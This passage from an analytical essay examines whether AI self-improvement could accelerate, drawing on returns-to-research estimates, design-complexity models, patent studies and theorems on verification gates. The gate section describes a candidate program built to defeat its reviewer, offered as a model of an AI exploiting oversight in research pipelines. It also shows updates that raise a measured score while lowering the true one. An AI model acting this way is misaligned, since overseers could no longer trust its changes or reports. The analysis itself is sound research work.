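where L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. The exponent β is positive and makes each new idea harder to find than the last. With a fixed number of human researchers, this equation gives growth slower than exponential. But suppose AI does the research and A measures how efficiently it uses its chips. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so L is proportional to A, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. That is more than 1 whenever λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that r = λ/β is greater than 1.

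The sharp line between growth that slows down and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time depends partly on the form of the equation. Ord gives the example of Ȧ = A log A, in which A grows faster than exponentially but never reaches infinity in a finite time. Starting from 10, A would pass through 100, 10,000 and 100,000,000 at equal intervals. An estimate of r above 1 is therefore stronger evidence of some acceleration than of an eventual singularity.

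### Estimates for AI software

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If the computation AI software needs for the same result halves each year while the number of researchers doubles, r is 1.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares his estimate with earlier ones. Two come from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range based on several areas of software, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published estimates for vision and language models with the research organisation Epoch AI that same year. Ege Erdil and two colleagues studied chess programs in 2024.

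| Estimate | Data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

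Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. The chess figure is the lowest, and the highest is the figure for language models, the systems most likely to improve themselves. Since the outcome changes at 1, these estimates are not enough to tell whether software research alone could sustain an acceleration.

The largest disagreement is about how fast efficiency has grown. Tadepalli pools four estimates. The one he considers most relevant is based on the falling price of running freely available models at a fixed score on a science test, and implies a gain of 3.2 times a year. Another is based on 231 language models trained between 2012 and 2023. The computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year.

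A team led by Hans Gundlach got a far lower figure. It retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, of which 2,700-fold came from changes that help only at large scale. Changes that work at any scale account for the remaining gain of about 2.6 times, or 9% a year. Dividing that rate by Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff gives an r of about 0.1.

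This matters because the models describe what would happen if software improved while the number of chips stayed fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further has no effect. Growth data collected while T was rising would not reveal this limit.

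Tadepalli acknowledges weaknesses in his estimate. He measures research input by counting staff, mostly since late 2022, and finds that it grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The price data cover April 2024 to November 2025. For that reason alone, the true ratio could be well above or below 1.07.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Tadepalli's larger complaint about earlier work is that it treats researchers as interchangeable. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates two ways in which AI can improve AI research. Efficiency is how much output a chip produces on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all.

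Neither efficiency nor capability improvements are enough alone for an explosion. If efficiency grows but AI can never do certain tasks, people have to do them, and those tasks eventually limit how fast everything else can grow. If capability grows but efficiency does not, a fixed number of chips is divided among more and more tasks, leaving less compute for each. Each kind of improvement has its own returns parameter, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. The efficiency parameter is the 1.07 in the table. For capability, Tadepalli's baseline is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

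The capability figure relies on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model completes half of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He then uses the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to convert that length into a share of research. At his baseline, each doubling of the length lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

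In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, the efficiency return exceeded 1 in 56% of cases, the capability return in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the simulations only reflect the spread in the published evidence and assume the model is right. The more robust result is that the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of cases, which makes efficiency the more likely obstacle.

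However, his measure of capability, task length, is a poor guide to foresight. Some changes to a system's training take a person ten minutes to make and months to evaluate, and someone who can write the change quickly may have no idea what it will do. Task length is a reasonable stand-in for difficulty in programming, where METR's tasks come from, but less obviously so in judging which experiment to run.

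### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Estimates of r assume that AI has already replaced human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the partial help AI gives researchers today is enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and chips. This requires a loop in which better software raises capabilities, better capabilities increase research effort, and more effort improves the software again. Progress accelerates if a 1% improvement in software leads, after one pass through the loop, to more than another 1%, so the three numbers that measure the strength of each step must multiply to more than 1.

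They set the effect of research effort on software to 1, since both grew about threefold a year in the data they use. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many tests, and find that a 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The remaining number is how much each extra point increases research effort, and acceleration requires about 15%.

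Cunningham and colleagues compare this with reports from the AI company Anthropic about its own work. Its model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's benefits to engineers were not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers later estimated their own speed-up at about four times. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even if it were right, it would mean only 9% per point, below the threshold. At 15% per point, 16 points would have made research more than nine times as productive.

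The 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect later points to add more than earlier ones. Slightly improving a model that can barely write code does little to help a researcher. The average could therefore stay below the threshold for some time after the newest models have passed it.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point using a quantity like an epidemic's reproduction number. It measures whether each improvement leads to more or less than one further improvement of the same size. Self-amplifying growth can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid without amplifying itself, for example because companies are buying more chips.

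In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers behind the 15% threshold call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. One of their assumptions already looks doubtful, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency is not keeping pace, the return to effort is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

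An acceleration might also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If each takes an hour and AI makes one almost instant, the total time falls from two hours to about one and then stops falling. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an AI to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. Growth measured while AI is making the easier improvements will look faster than the growth that follows.

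### Harder ideas and more researchers

The wider economy has a much longer record than AI does. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find, based partly on a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, who studied fields from agriculture to semiconductors. They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

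This is strong evidence that β is greater than zero, so a constant number of researchers would have made slower and slower progress. But r can still exceed 1. Chip density doubled about 20 times over those four decades, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Dividing one by the other gives an r of nearly 5, so density grew much faster than the number of researchers even though chips became harder to improve.

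Chips are an unusually favourable case, and most fields got much less from their growing research budgets. Faster chips also did little to improve the people who designed them, as Yudkowsky guessed about Intel, so the industry had to keep hiring, and its high ratio never led to a self-sustaining explosion. Thorstad's argument works against a self-improving AI only if ideas get harder to find faster than the AI's ability to find them grows. Evidence from human industries cannot establish that, because their researchers didn't improve along with the product.

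Research input might also grow for reasons other than a self-sustaining loop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accounts for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. In its conservative scenario, total research effort still grows about fivefold a year in the decade after AI matches human researchers, which multiplies it by about ten million over the decade. Even if r were only 0.5, that much input would multiply output by roughly 3,000.

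Growth like this could be dramatic, although with r below 1 it would slow down once the extra input stopped. It also wouldn't require any individual AI researcher to get better at foreseeing what a change will do, because ten million times as many researchers can make a lot of progress by trying more things.

### The evidence from human brains

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* uses evolution to study how the return on effort changes as minds improve. Evolution is the only well-documented case of a process producing steadily better general intelligence. Over several million years, human ancestors' brains grew to roughly three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Natural selection did not become a more effective process during that time, so Yudkowsky treated the effort it applied as roughly constant.

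If improvements in general intelligence had become much harder to find, the later stages of evolution from apes to people should have taken far longer than the earlier ones, but the fossil record shows no such slowdown. He concluded that returns did not fall steeply over that range. Unlike in natural selection, each gain in a self-improving AI would also add to the effort that goes into further improvement. In the simplest model, if constant effort produces steady gains, effort that rises in proportion to intelligence produces exponential growth.

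The problem is the assumption of constant effort. As human ancestors became more social and began to use tools and language, extra intelligence may have become more useful, so natural selection may have favoured it more strongly. Populations also grew, and a larger population produces more mutations to select from. Either change would have hidden diminishing returns. Brain size is also only a rough measure of intelligence, as Branwen's own survey of animals shows. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a person 86 billion, and he thinks each added neuron probably helped less than the one before, though together they made an enormous difference.

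Evolution also has no foresight, so it is an odd precedent for how foresight grows. At most, Yudkowsky's argument shows that, over that range, better designs were close enough together for blind search to keep finding them with a very large number of tests. This counts against the idea that brains became much harder to improve as they grew more complex. It doesn't show what happens beyond human intelligence, or whether the same search would be practical if every test took weeks of training.

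### What a single number leaves out

The returns parameter r combines the designer's foresight, the resources needed for testing and the amount of labour into one number. Suppose a system of twice the intelligence needs twice as many successful changes to build. If the designer's foresight does not improve, only half as many of its attempts may succeed, as happens with random changes in Fisher's model when the number of traits rises from 100 to 400. It then needs four times as many attempts, so p is 2, r is 0.5 and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. A designer with enough extra foresight to keep its success rate steady needs only twice as many attempts, so p and r are both 1 and growth is steadily exponential. However, r alone does not show whether its value came from better foresight, tests that use fewer resources or an easier problem.

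The distinction matters if the number of chips stops growing, as in the software-only models. The historical estimates come from a period in which companies rapidly expanded their computing power and used much of it for testing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. Without more chips, designers could not keep expanding their tests in the same way. They would have to get more from each experiment, partly by predicting better which ones are worth running. If their predictions did not improve, an r estimated from the earlier period would be too high.

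Ord makes a related criticism of the standard models, which treat improvement mostly as efficiency. He thinks they describe an "efficiency explosion", or a labour explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. Doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher. Together the copies can try twice as many changes, but each foresees only as much as before. Ord considers such a model something of a lower bound, because the AI could also spend its effort on becoming more intelligent. Tadepalli's capability measure only partly answers this criticism. His model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement, because an AI that became better than any person at choosing research directions would count as more efficient at that task.

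Foresight may also grow unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with changes that take few resources to check, such as making a model run faster, and least with those that take many, such as changing a model's basic architecture. An r estimated from the first kind of change would be weak evidence about r for the second.

The models also tend to leave out how long one round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. If every generation took a month and multiplied capability by 2, then 4, then 8, and so on, capability would be about 3 × 10²³ times higher after a year, but still finite. Capability can approach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time also shrinks towards zero. The time needed for testing makes that hard. A system with 1,000 ideas, each needing 12 hours of training and evaluation on all of its computers, would take about 1.4 years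 to test them one after another. If it could tell in advance which 50 were promising, it would need 25 days. A model has to represent the parts of a design, and how many of them the designer can see, to show whether the designer can keep making that kind of selection as its designs grow.

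## Models and patent data on designers who see only part of a design

Fisher's model describes a designer with no foresight, because every mutation goes in a random direction. A small extension covers a designer who foresees some effects of a change and misses others. The extension is simple, illustrative arithmetic and does not come from Fisher or the biologists who developed his model.

### How many side effects a designer can miss

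Suppose one trait of a design is a distance d from its best value and all the others are already right. The designer moves that trait a distance g in the right direction, which also disturbs other traits. The designer foresees and corrects for all but u of these disturbances. Each missed disturbance shifts its trait by a random amount with standard deviation σ.

The square of the distance to the optimum is the sum of the squared errors in all the traits. Before the change it is d². Afterwards it is (d − g)² from the trait the designer meant to change, plus an average of uσ² from the traits disturbed without warning. The change therefore helps on average only if

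2dg − g² > uσ²

The left side is the gain from the intended change, and the right side is the loss from the missed side effects. If d is 10, g is 1 and σ is 0.5, the gain is 19 and the loss is 0.25 per missed side effect, so the gain exceeds the loss only if the designer misses fewer than 76 side effects.

A designer who foresees 90% of side effects reaches this limit when a change affects 760 other traits, and one who foresees 99% reaches it at 7,600. The last column of the table assumes that a change to the first version affects 100 other traits and that this number doubles with each version.

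| Share of side effects foreseen | Affected traits at the limit | First version past the limit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76 | 1st |
| 90% | 760 | 4th |
| 99% | 7,600 | 8th |
| 99.9% | 76,000 | 11th |

Each tenfold cut in the share of missed side effects allows only three or four more versions. Foreseeing a constant share of side effects delays the problems caused by complexity but doesn't prevent them. To stay within the limit indefinitely, this designer would have to halve the share it misses every time the number of side effects doubles, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on.

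Testing does not raise the limit much. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, a change with 80 missed side effects still helps about four times in ten, so the limit barely affects a designer who can test changes and discard the bad ones. With 100 missed side effects, a change helps about one time in 28, and with 120, less than one time in a thousand.

Larger gains let the designer miss more side effects, up to a point. If g is 5 and σ stays the same, the designer can miss almost 300. A change gains the most, d², when it puts the trait exactly right, and the limit is then 400. The limit also falls as the design gets better. With g at 1 again, it is 36 when d is 5 and 12 when d is 2, because a nearly finished design has little left to gain, while missed side effects can do just as much harm.

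All this assumes that side effects are the same size however small the change. If they shrink in proportion to it, a small enough change always helps, so missed side effects slow progress rather than stop it. Suppose each side effect is typically half the size of the intended change, and d is 10 again. With 76 missed side effects, the best step is 0.5, and it reduces the squared distance from 100 to 95 on average. With 760, the best step is about 0.05 and the reduction is about 0.5, so missing ten times as many side effects makes progress about ten times slower.

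The model also treats side effects as independent and similar in size. Real side effects are often harmless, but occasionally one ruins the whole design, so counting them is only a rough guide.

### Searching with a partial map

A designer can also use partial knowledge to decide where to look. *Looking forward and looking backward* (Gavetti and Levinthal, 2000) studied this with computer simulations of organisations choosing their policies. The simulations used the NK model, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman developed to study evolution. N is the number of choices, and K is the number of other choices that affect each one's payoff.

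When K is 0, a searcher can settle each choice separately and reach the best combination. When K is as high as possible, changing one choice alters the payoff of all the others, so neighbouring combinations have unrelated values. With ten yes-or-no choices there are 1,024 combinations, each with ten neighbours that differ in one choice. The chance that a combination beats all ten is 1 in 11, so there are about 93 local optima, and a searcher who changes one choice at a time gets stuck at the first one they reach. Between these extremes, *Patterned Interactions in Complex Systems* reports that for any fixed pattern of interactions, more interactions mean more local optima.

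Gavetti and Levinthal compared two kinds of search. In experiential search, an organisation changes one choice at a time and learns from the result. In cognitive search, it uses a simplified map with fewer dimensions than the real landscape. If the map shows only three of the ten choices, it has eight regions, each standing for 128 real combinations. A fair map would give each region the average value of its combinations. The organisation can pick the best region without trying anything, but the map doesn't help with the other seven choices.

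*Looking forward and looking backward* found that even crude maps were a powerful guide. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, organisations that used maps tended to dominate when the simulation included selection pressure. Maps and trial and error worked best together, because the map gave trial and error a good place to start and kept it from wandering. So a map of a small part of a design can be valuable, provided that part includes the choices that matter most.

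AcaWiki reports that organisations that switched to a new map did much worse than those that kept the old one, although Gavetti and Levinthal concluded that switching can sometimes work. A self-improving AI would run the same risk each time it adopted a new kind of design.

The maps in these simulations were also simplified pictures of the right landscape, whereas a designer who relies on experience may have a detailed map of the wrong one. Farjoun (2008) describes a 2005 simulation by Gavetti, Levinthal and Jan Rivkin in which managers facing a new industry recall policies that worked in similar ones, then improve them by local search. This worked especially well when the managers identified the characteristics that distinguish their industry. An AI that applies lessons from earlier versions must likewise know which features of the old design made those lessons true.

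### Science as a map

Scientific theory is one of the main guides for human inventors. Fleming and Sorenson (2004), in *Science as a map in technological search*, treat invention as a search through combinations of components. They argue that science leads inventors more directly to useful combinations, rules out fruitless ones and encourages them to continue after early failures. They also argue that it helps most when the components are strongly coupled, meaning that a change to one alters how well the others work.

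This fits the simulations. If components are independent, an inventor can improve them one at a time and has little need for theory. If they are coupled, trial and error gets stuck, and a theory that predicts how they will work together is much more useful. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Navigating the Technology Landscape of Innovation* similarly advises companies aiming for the high peaks of the landscape to reduce their risk by first learning the science behind their technologies.

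Fleming and Sorenson studied this using patents, which are a useful but incomplete record of invention. Inventors rarely patent their failures, so patents are weak evidence of how many attempts a theory saved. Inventors who use more science may also have larger budgets or better colleagues, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the theory. And most inventors use theories that other people have already worked out, while an AI changing its own training would have few reliable theories to use.

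### Why connected designs improve slowly

The most exact model of coupling and improvement is in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2011). It explains why costs fall by a steady percentage, typically 20%, each time cumulative production doubles. Engineers have known of this pattern since a study of aircraft production in the 1930s.

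In the model, a technology has n components, each with its own cost. Changing one component affects d components, including itself. Each attempt at improvement works as follows:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components that it affects.
3. Draw new random costs for all of them.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

A parameter γ measures how rare good new versions of a component are. The chance that a random new version costs less than some small amount c is proportional to c^γ. If γ is 1, halving a component's cost halves the chance that the next random version will beat it. When a change affects d components together, halving all their costs makes the next success 2^(γd) times rarer. Each halving therefore takes 2^(γd) times as many attempts as the one before, and over the long run

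cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/γd)

| Components affected (d), with γ = 1 | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Attempts for each halving, compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many |
| 5 | 13% | 32 times as many |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times as many |

The typical 20% corresponds to a γd of about 3. The total number of components, n, does not appear in the exponent. More components lengthen the initial slow period, but the long-run rate depends on how many components each change affects.

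In real designs, components differ in how many others they affect. McNerney and colleagues show that the slowest-improving component then determines the long-run rate of improvement. For each component, they find the smallest group of components that an inventor can change to improve it. The size of the largest of these groups, called d*, replaces d in the formula. In one simulated design, the smallest group had four members for one component and at most two for every other. That component eventually made up most of the total cost, which stayed flat for long periods and fell suddenly on the rare occasions when an attempt to improve the component succeeded. Designs without such a bottleneck improved more smoothly.

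The inventor in this model has no foresight, and McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer "should be able to do better". As an illustration that is not part of their paper, suppose the designer can hold the components it foresees at their present costs, so that only the intended component and the missed ones change at random. If γ is 1, a change affects 30 other components and the designer foresees 27 of them, then 4 components change at random instead of 31. Each halving of cost then takes 16 times as many attempts as the last, compared with more than two billion times for a designer without foresight. If the change affects 120 others and the designer still foresees 90%, 13 components change at random and the factor is 8,192. As in the extension of Fisher's model, the same share of foresight helps less in a larger design.

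McNerney and colleagues illustrated the cost curve with historical data on coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors. All four fit a curve of the predicted shape reasonably well. But the researchers did not measure how connected these technologies are, so they did not test whether connections slow improvement. They proposed doing so with design structure matrices, tables of which components of a product affect which others. They warned that γ would be hard to measure separately, and that anyone running the test would need a substitute for the number of attempts, such as cumulative production or research spending.

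### A test with patents

Basnet and Magee (2017) ran a test of this kind in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*. It covered 27 technologies, from aircraft to optical telecommunications, which improved by between 3% and 65% a year. In their extension of the model, a technology's yearly rate of improvement is proportional to 1/d. Design structure matrices were available for almost none of these technologies, so Basnet and Magee estimated the interactions from the text of patents.

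Two researchers first read 60 patents in five fields to find words that inventors use when one part of a design causes trouble for another. In one patent, for example, a capacitor had to be sealed to "prevent" leaking liquid from damaging nearby electronics. The researchers rejected "problem" because inventors often used it to mean something else, and "parasitic" because it never appeared in 12 of the 27 fields. They kept six words or word roots, covering "prevent", "undesirable", "requirement", "failure", "disadvantage" and "overcome". They then counted these in about 100 of the most-cited patents from each field, adjusting for text length.

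Fields that used these words less improved faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56 (p = 0.002). Basnet and Magee repeated the calculation on 20 random groups of 14 fields, and the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.81.

A correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 31% of the variation in improvement rates. Basnet and Magee think much of the rest could come from how performance changes with the size of a device, which their model includes and their word count does not. The count is also a crude measure of interactions. Aircraft patents used the six words most, but they may mention failure often because failures in flight kill people, and safety rules could slow improvement there even if aircraft components interacted no more than those in other fields. The study is therefore moderate evidence that interactions slow improvement, and weak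 evidence for the exact 1/d relationship.

The patent data are even weaker evidence of how much foresight reduces the slowdown from interactions, because inventors in all 27 fields were already using foresight. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises McNerney's model and its predecessors for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. The patent data come from real technologies, whose development included this exchange, and the fields with more interactions still tended to improve more slowly.

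### Keeping side effects local

Modular design also helps, by reducing how many parts a change affects. In McNerney's formula, a design with 10,000 components improves at the same long-run rate as one with 100 if each change affects the same number of components in both. In the extension of Fisher's model, a designer who foresees 90% of side effects never reaches the limit if no change affects more than 760 traits.

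How far designers can do this depends partly on physics. Basnet and Magee summarise the engineer Daniel Whitney's comparison of computer chips with machines that handle a lot of power, such as jet engines. Chips process information using very little power, so their designers can waste some of it by deliberately mismatching the electrical properties of connected parts, so that one hardly affects another. A machine that has to transmit power efficiently needs its parts to match, which makes them depend on each other. High power also produces heat and other side effects on a similar scale, and limits on weight and space lead engineers to give one component several jobs.

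Software has no weight, and its parts are easier to separate than those of physical products. *Complexity and technological evolution* reviews studies suggesting that as programs grow, the coupling between their modules may increase in absolute terms but not as a share of all possible couplings. However, the number of possible couplings grows much faster than the number of modules. Ten modules have 45 possible pairs and twenty have 190, so if the share stays constant, a typical module in the larger program is coupled to about twice as many others. The number of couplings per module matters to a designer who must foresee the effects of a change, even if the share stays the same.

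When a design isn't fully modular, the designer has to predict how its parts interact. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* argues that researchers can work out afterward how an innovation affected the cost of solar power, but to predict the effect of one that changes several components, they would have to model how those components interact.

An AI system contains both kinds of design. The programs that prepare its data or schedule its chips are ordinary software. The trained network is closer to the power machine, since the same numbers in it contribute to many abilities. An AI that improved mainly by rewriting its surrounding software might keep the side effects of its changes local for a long time, while one that changed its own training would have much more to foresee.

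### From human inventors to an AI designer

The simulations show what follows from their assumptions, but they cannot show how many side effects a change to an AI model has, or what share of them the AI would foresee.

The patent studies cover real designs, but the inventors are human. McNerney and colleagues say that γ depends on both how hard the problem is and how effective the inventors are. A cleverer designer should therefore have a lower γ, which could make up for a higher d*. If d* doubles over successive AI versions, γ has to halve to keep the same rate of improvement per doubling of attempts. In the growth models, with performance as the inverse of cost, the returns parameter r is 1/(γd*). Since d* is never less than 1, r can exceed 1 only if γ is below 1. Human technologies with a γd* of about 3 have an r of only about 1/3, but that reflects what human inventors achieved and doesn't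 limit what an AI could achieve.

An AI could also make far more attempts than people can. With γd* at 3, every eightfold increase in attempts still halves the cost, so enough experiments would bring rapid progress for a while.

The largest difference between a human inventor and a self-improving AI is that the human's mistakes usually affect only the invention. Someone who misjudges a new solar cell can examine the failure the next day with the same mind as before. If an AI changes its own training and misses a side effect, that side effect may damage its successor's ability to predict changes or to notice that something has gone wrong. None of these models includes a designer whose own judgement can be disturbed by a change.

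## Theorems about judging changes to oneself

A mistaken change could damage an AI's own judgement, so it would be safer to establish beforehand that the new version will be better. Logicians and computer scientists have proved several results about how far any system, however intelligent, can do this.

A designer who wants to know in advance that a change is an improvement needs a standard for what counts as better and a way to predict how well the new version will meet it. Standards usually cover behaviour in situations that have not yet arisen, over runs of any length. Tests can cover only some of those situations, so a guarantee about the rest has to come from reasoning about the new version's code.

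In an automated system, a verification gate, such as a test suite, a reviewer or a proof checker, accepts or rejects each proposed change. An ideal gate would be sound, meaning it accepts only improvements, and complete, meaning it accepts every improvement.

### A candidate that defeats its gate

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can be both sound and complete for all programs. They used a very simple standard, under which a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The gate receives the code of the current program, p, and of a candidate replacement, q, and always reaches a verdict.

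Suppose p stops and outputs 0, so it scores 0. Let q be a program that does the following:

1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts the proposal, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects the proposal, output 1.

If the gate accepts q, q outputs 0 and scores no better than p, so the gate was wrong to accept it. If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1 and is a real improvement, so the gate was wrong to reject it. To run the first step, q needs its own code. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs that refer to themselves, guarantees that such a q exists.

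A more intelligent gate would fail too, because the gate already has q's complete code and q can run whatever gate it faces. A person can defeat a forecast of their lunch order in the same way, by hearing it and ordering something else. The proof also works for more realistic standards, such as the success rate on a benchmark, as long as the score depends on what a program does and some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

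### Rice's theorem

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property. For a fixed p, being an improvement on p is such a property.

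A perfect gate is impossible because it could solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. For any program M, we can build a candidate that runs M, ignores the result and outputs 1. The candidate scores 1 if M stops and 0 if it doesn't, so a perfect gate could determine whether M stops.

Here the candidate is hard to judge only because its behaviour depends on a computation of unknown length, not because it reacts to the gate. For example, M could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Nobody knows whether such a number exists, so nobody knows whether this candidate is an improvement.

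The candidate q adds a model of an AI that exploits its reviewer. A real proposer could question the reviewer, learn from earlier verdicts or read the reviewer's comments to work out how to get its changes accepted. Moser and colleagues say this problem could arise in automated research pipelines, where one AI model writes up ideas and experiments and another reviews them, as the pipelines become more autonomous. They do not claim that any existing pipeline has failed in this way.

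They also ruled out several ways around the theorem:

- *Asking for one improvement instead of a verdict on every candidate.* Suppose a searcher only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if there is one, and can read the code that generates the list. The generator can offer one candidate that outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if it doesn't, followed by endless copies of p. If the searcher picks the candidate, it has picked a failure. Otherwise it has missed the only improvement.
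- *Adding chance.* Suppose the gate tosses coins and gives the wrong verdict at most one time in three. A computer could work through every possible sequence of tosses and return the more common verdict. That would be a perfect gate without any chance in it, which the theorem excludes.
- *Keeping the gate secret.* A proposer that cannot see the gate's code cannot deliberately build q, but q still exists, and the proposer may learn to predict the gate from its verdicts.

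The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person's answer is not the output of a fixed program. It therefore does not settle whether people judge such changes any better.

### What a time limit restores

Real gates have deadlines. Suppose a gate runs each candidate for at most T steps, counts anything slower as a failure, considers at most B proposals, and limits the time for generating each one. It can then run the candidates one by one and return the first that scores higher than the current program. Moser and colleagues prove that this search always finds a candidate that raises the timed score if the B proposals include one, and never returns a candidate that fails to raise it.

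The trick with q no longer works, because q has to run the gate. The gate may run B candidates for up to T steps each, so it takes more than T steps itself. q therefore exceeds its own time limit before it gets the verdict, and scores 0. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them before it starts.

A check that is possible in principle can still be too slow to use. For an AI that acts in an environment, calculating the average reward exactly requires covering every sequence of observations the AI might receive. With 10 possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 3,200 years. A random sample of a few thousand sequences would usually give a good estimate of the average, but could not guarantee one.

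The guarantee also covers only the timed score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which every update raises this measured score and lowers the true one. In this version, which has ten tasks, the measured score counts tasks solved before the deadline, and the true score counts all tasks solved, however long they take.

| Version | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late to count | Not solved | Solved in all (true score) |
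|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one task and makes the AI give up on another that the old version solved slowly. The gate accepts all five updates, and the AI ends up solving half as many tasks as before. The gate cannot detect the loss of tasks that take longer than its deadline, so this happens without any version trying to fool it. Occasional tests with a longer deadline would reveal these losses, but nobody knows how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of those tests.

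The construction proves that this decline is possible but doesn't estimate how often it happens. It also shows how a little foresight can catch a fault that testing misses. In these programs, unlike in a trained network, giving up on a task is a line of code. A designer who read the code would see it immediately, but even a perfect measurement of the timed score would miss it.

### Changing only on proof

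A gate that rejects every change is sound but useless. A more useful gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that the change is an improvement. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a self-improving program that works this way.

A Gödel machine has a problem solver, which acts in the world, and a proof searcher. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and its utility function. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the program together with a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program alone. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

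Leaving the program alone includes continuing to search for something better, so a valid proof must show that the rewrite beats waiting for any later rewrite the searcher might find. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine cannot get stuck at a local maximum, the danger that Chalmers discussed. This conclusion is relative to the axioms and the initial searcher, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove from those same axioms.

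The machine needs to prove only which option is better, and this can take much less foresight than predicting how well either will turn out. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine controls an agent that has no food at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8.30. The machine can prove that setting off now is better than going hungry without working out the best route. It can also prove that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher is worth the moment the change takes, without calculating the exact benefit.

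As Schmidhuber acknowledges, the machine must miss some improvements. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some changes may help even though the machine cannot prove from its axioms that they do. The machine also misses changes whose proofs need more time or memory than it has.

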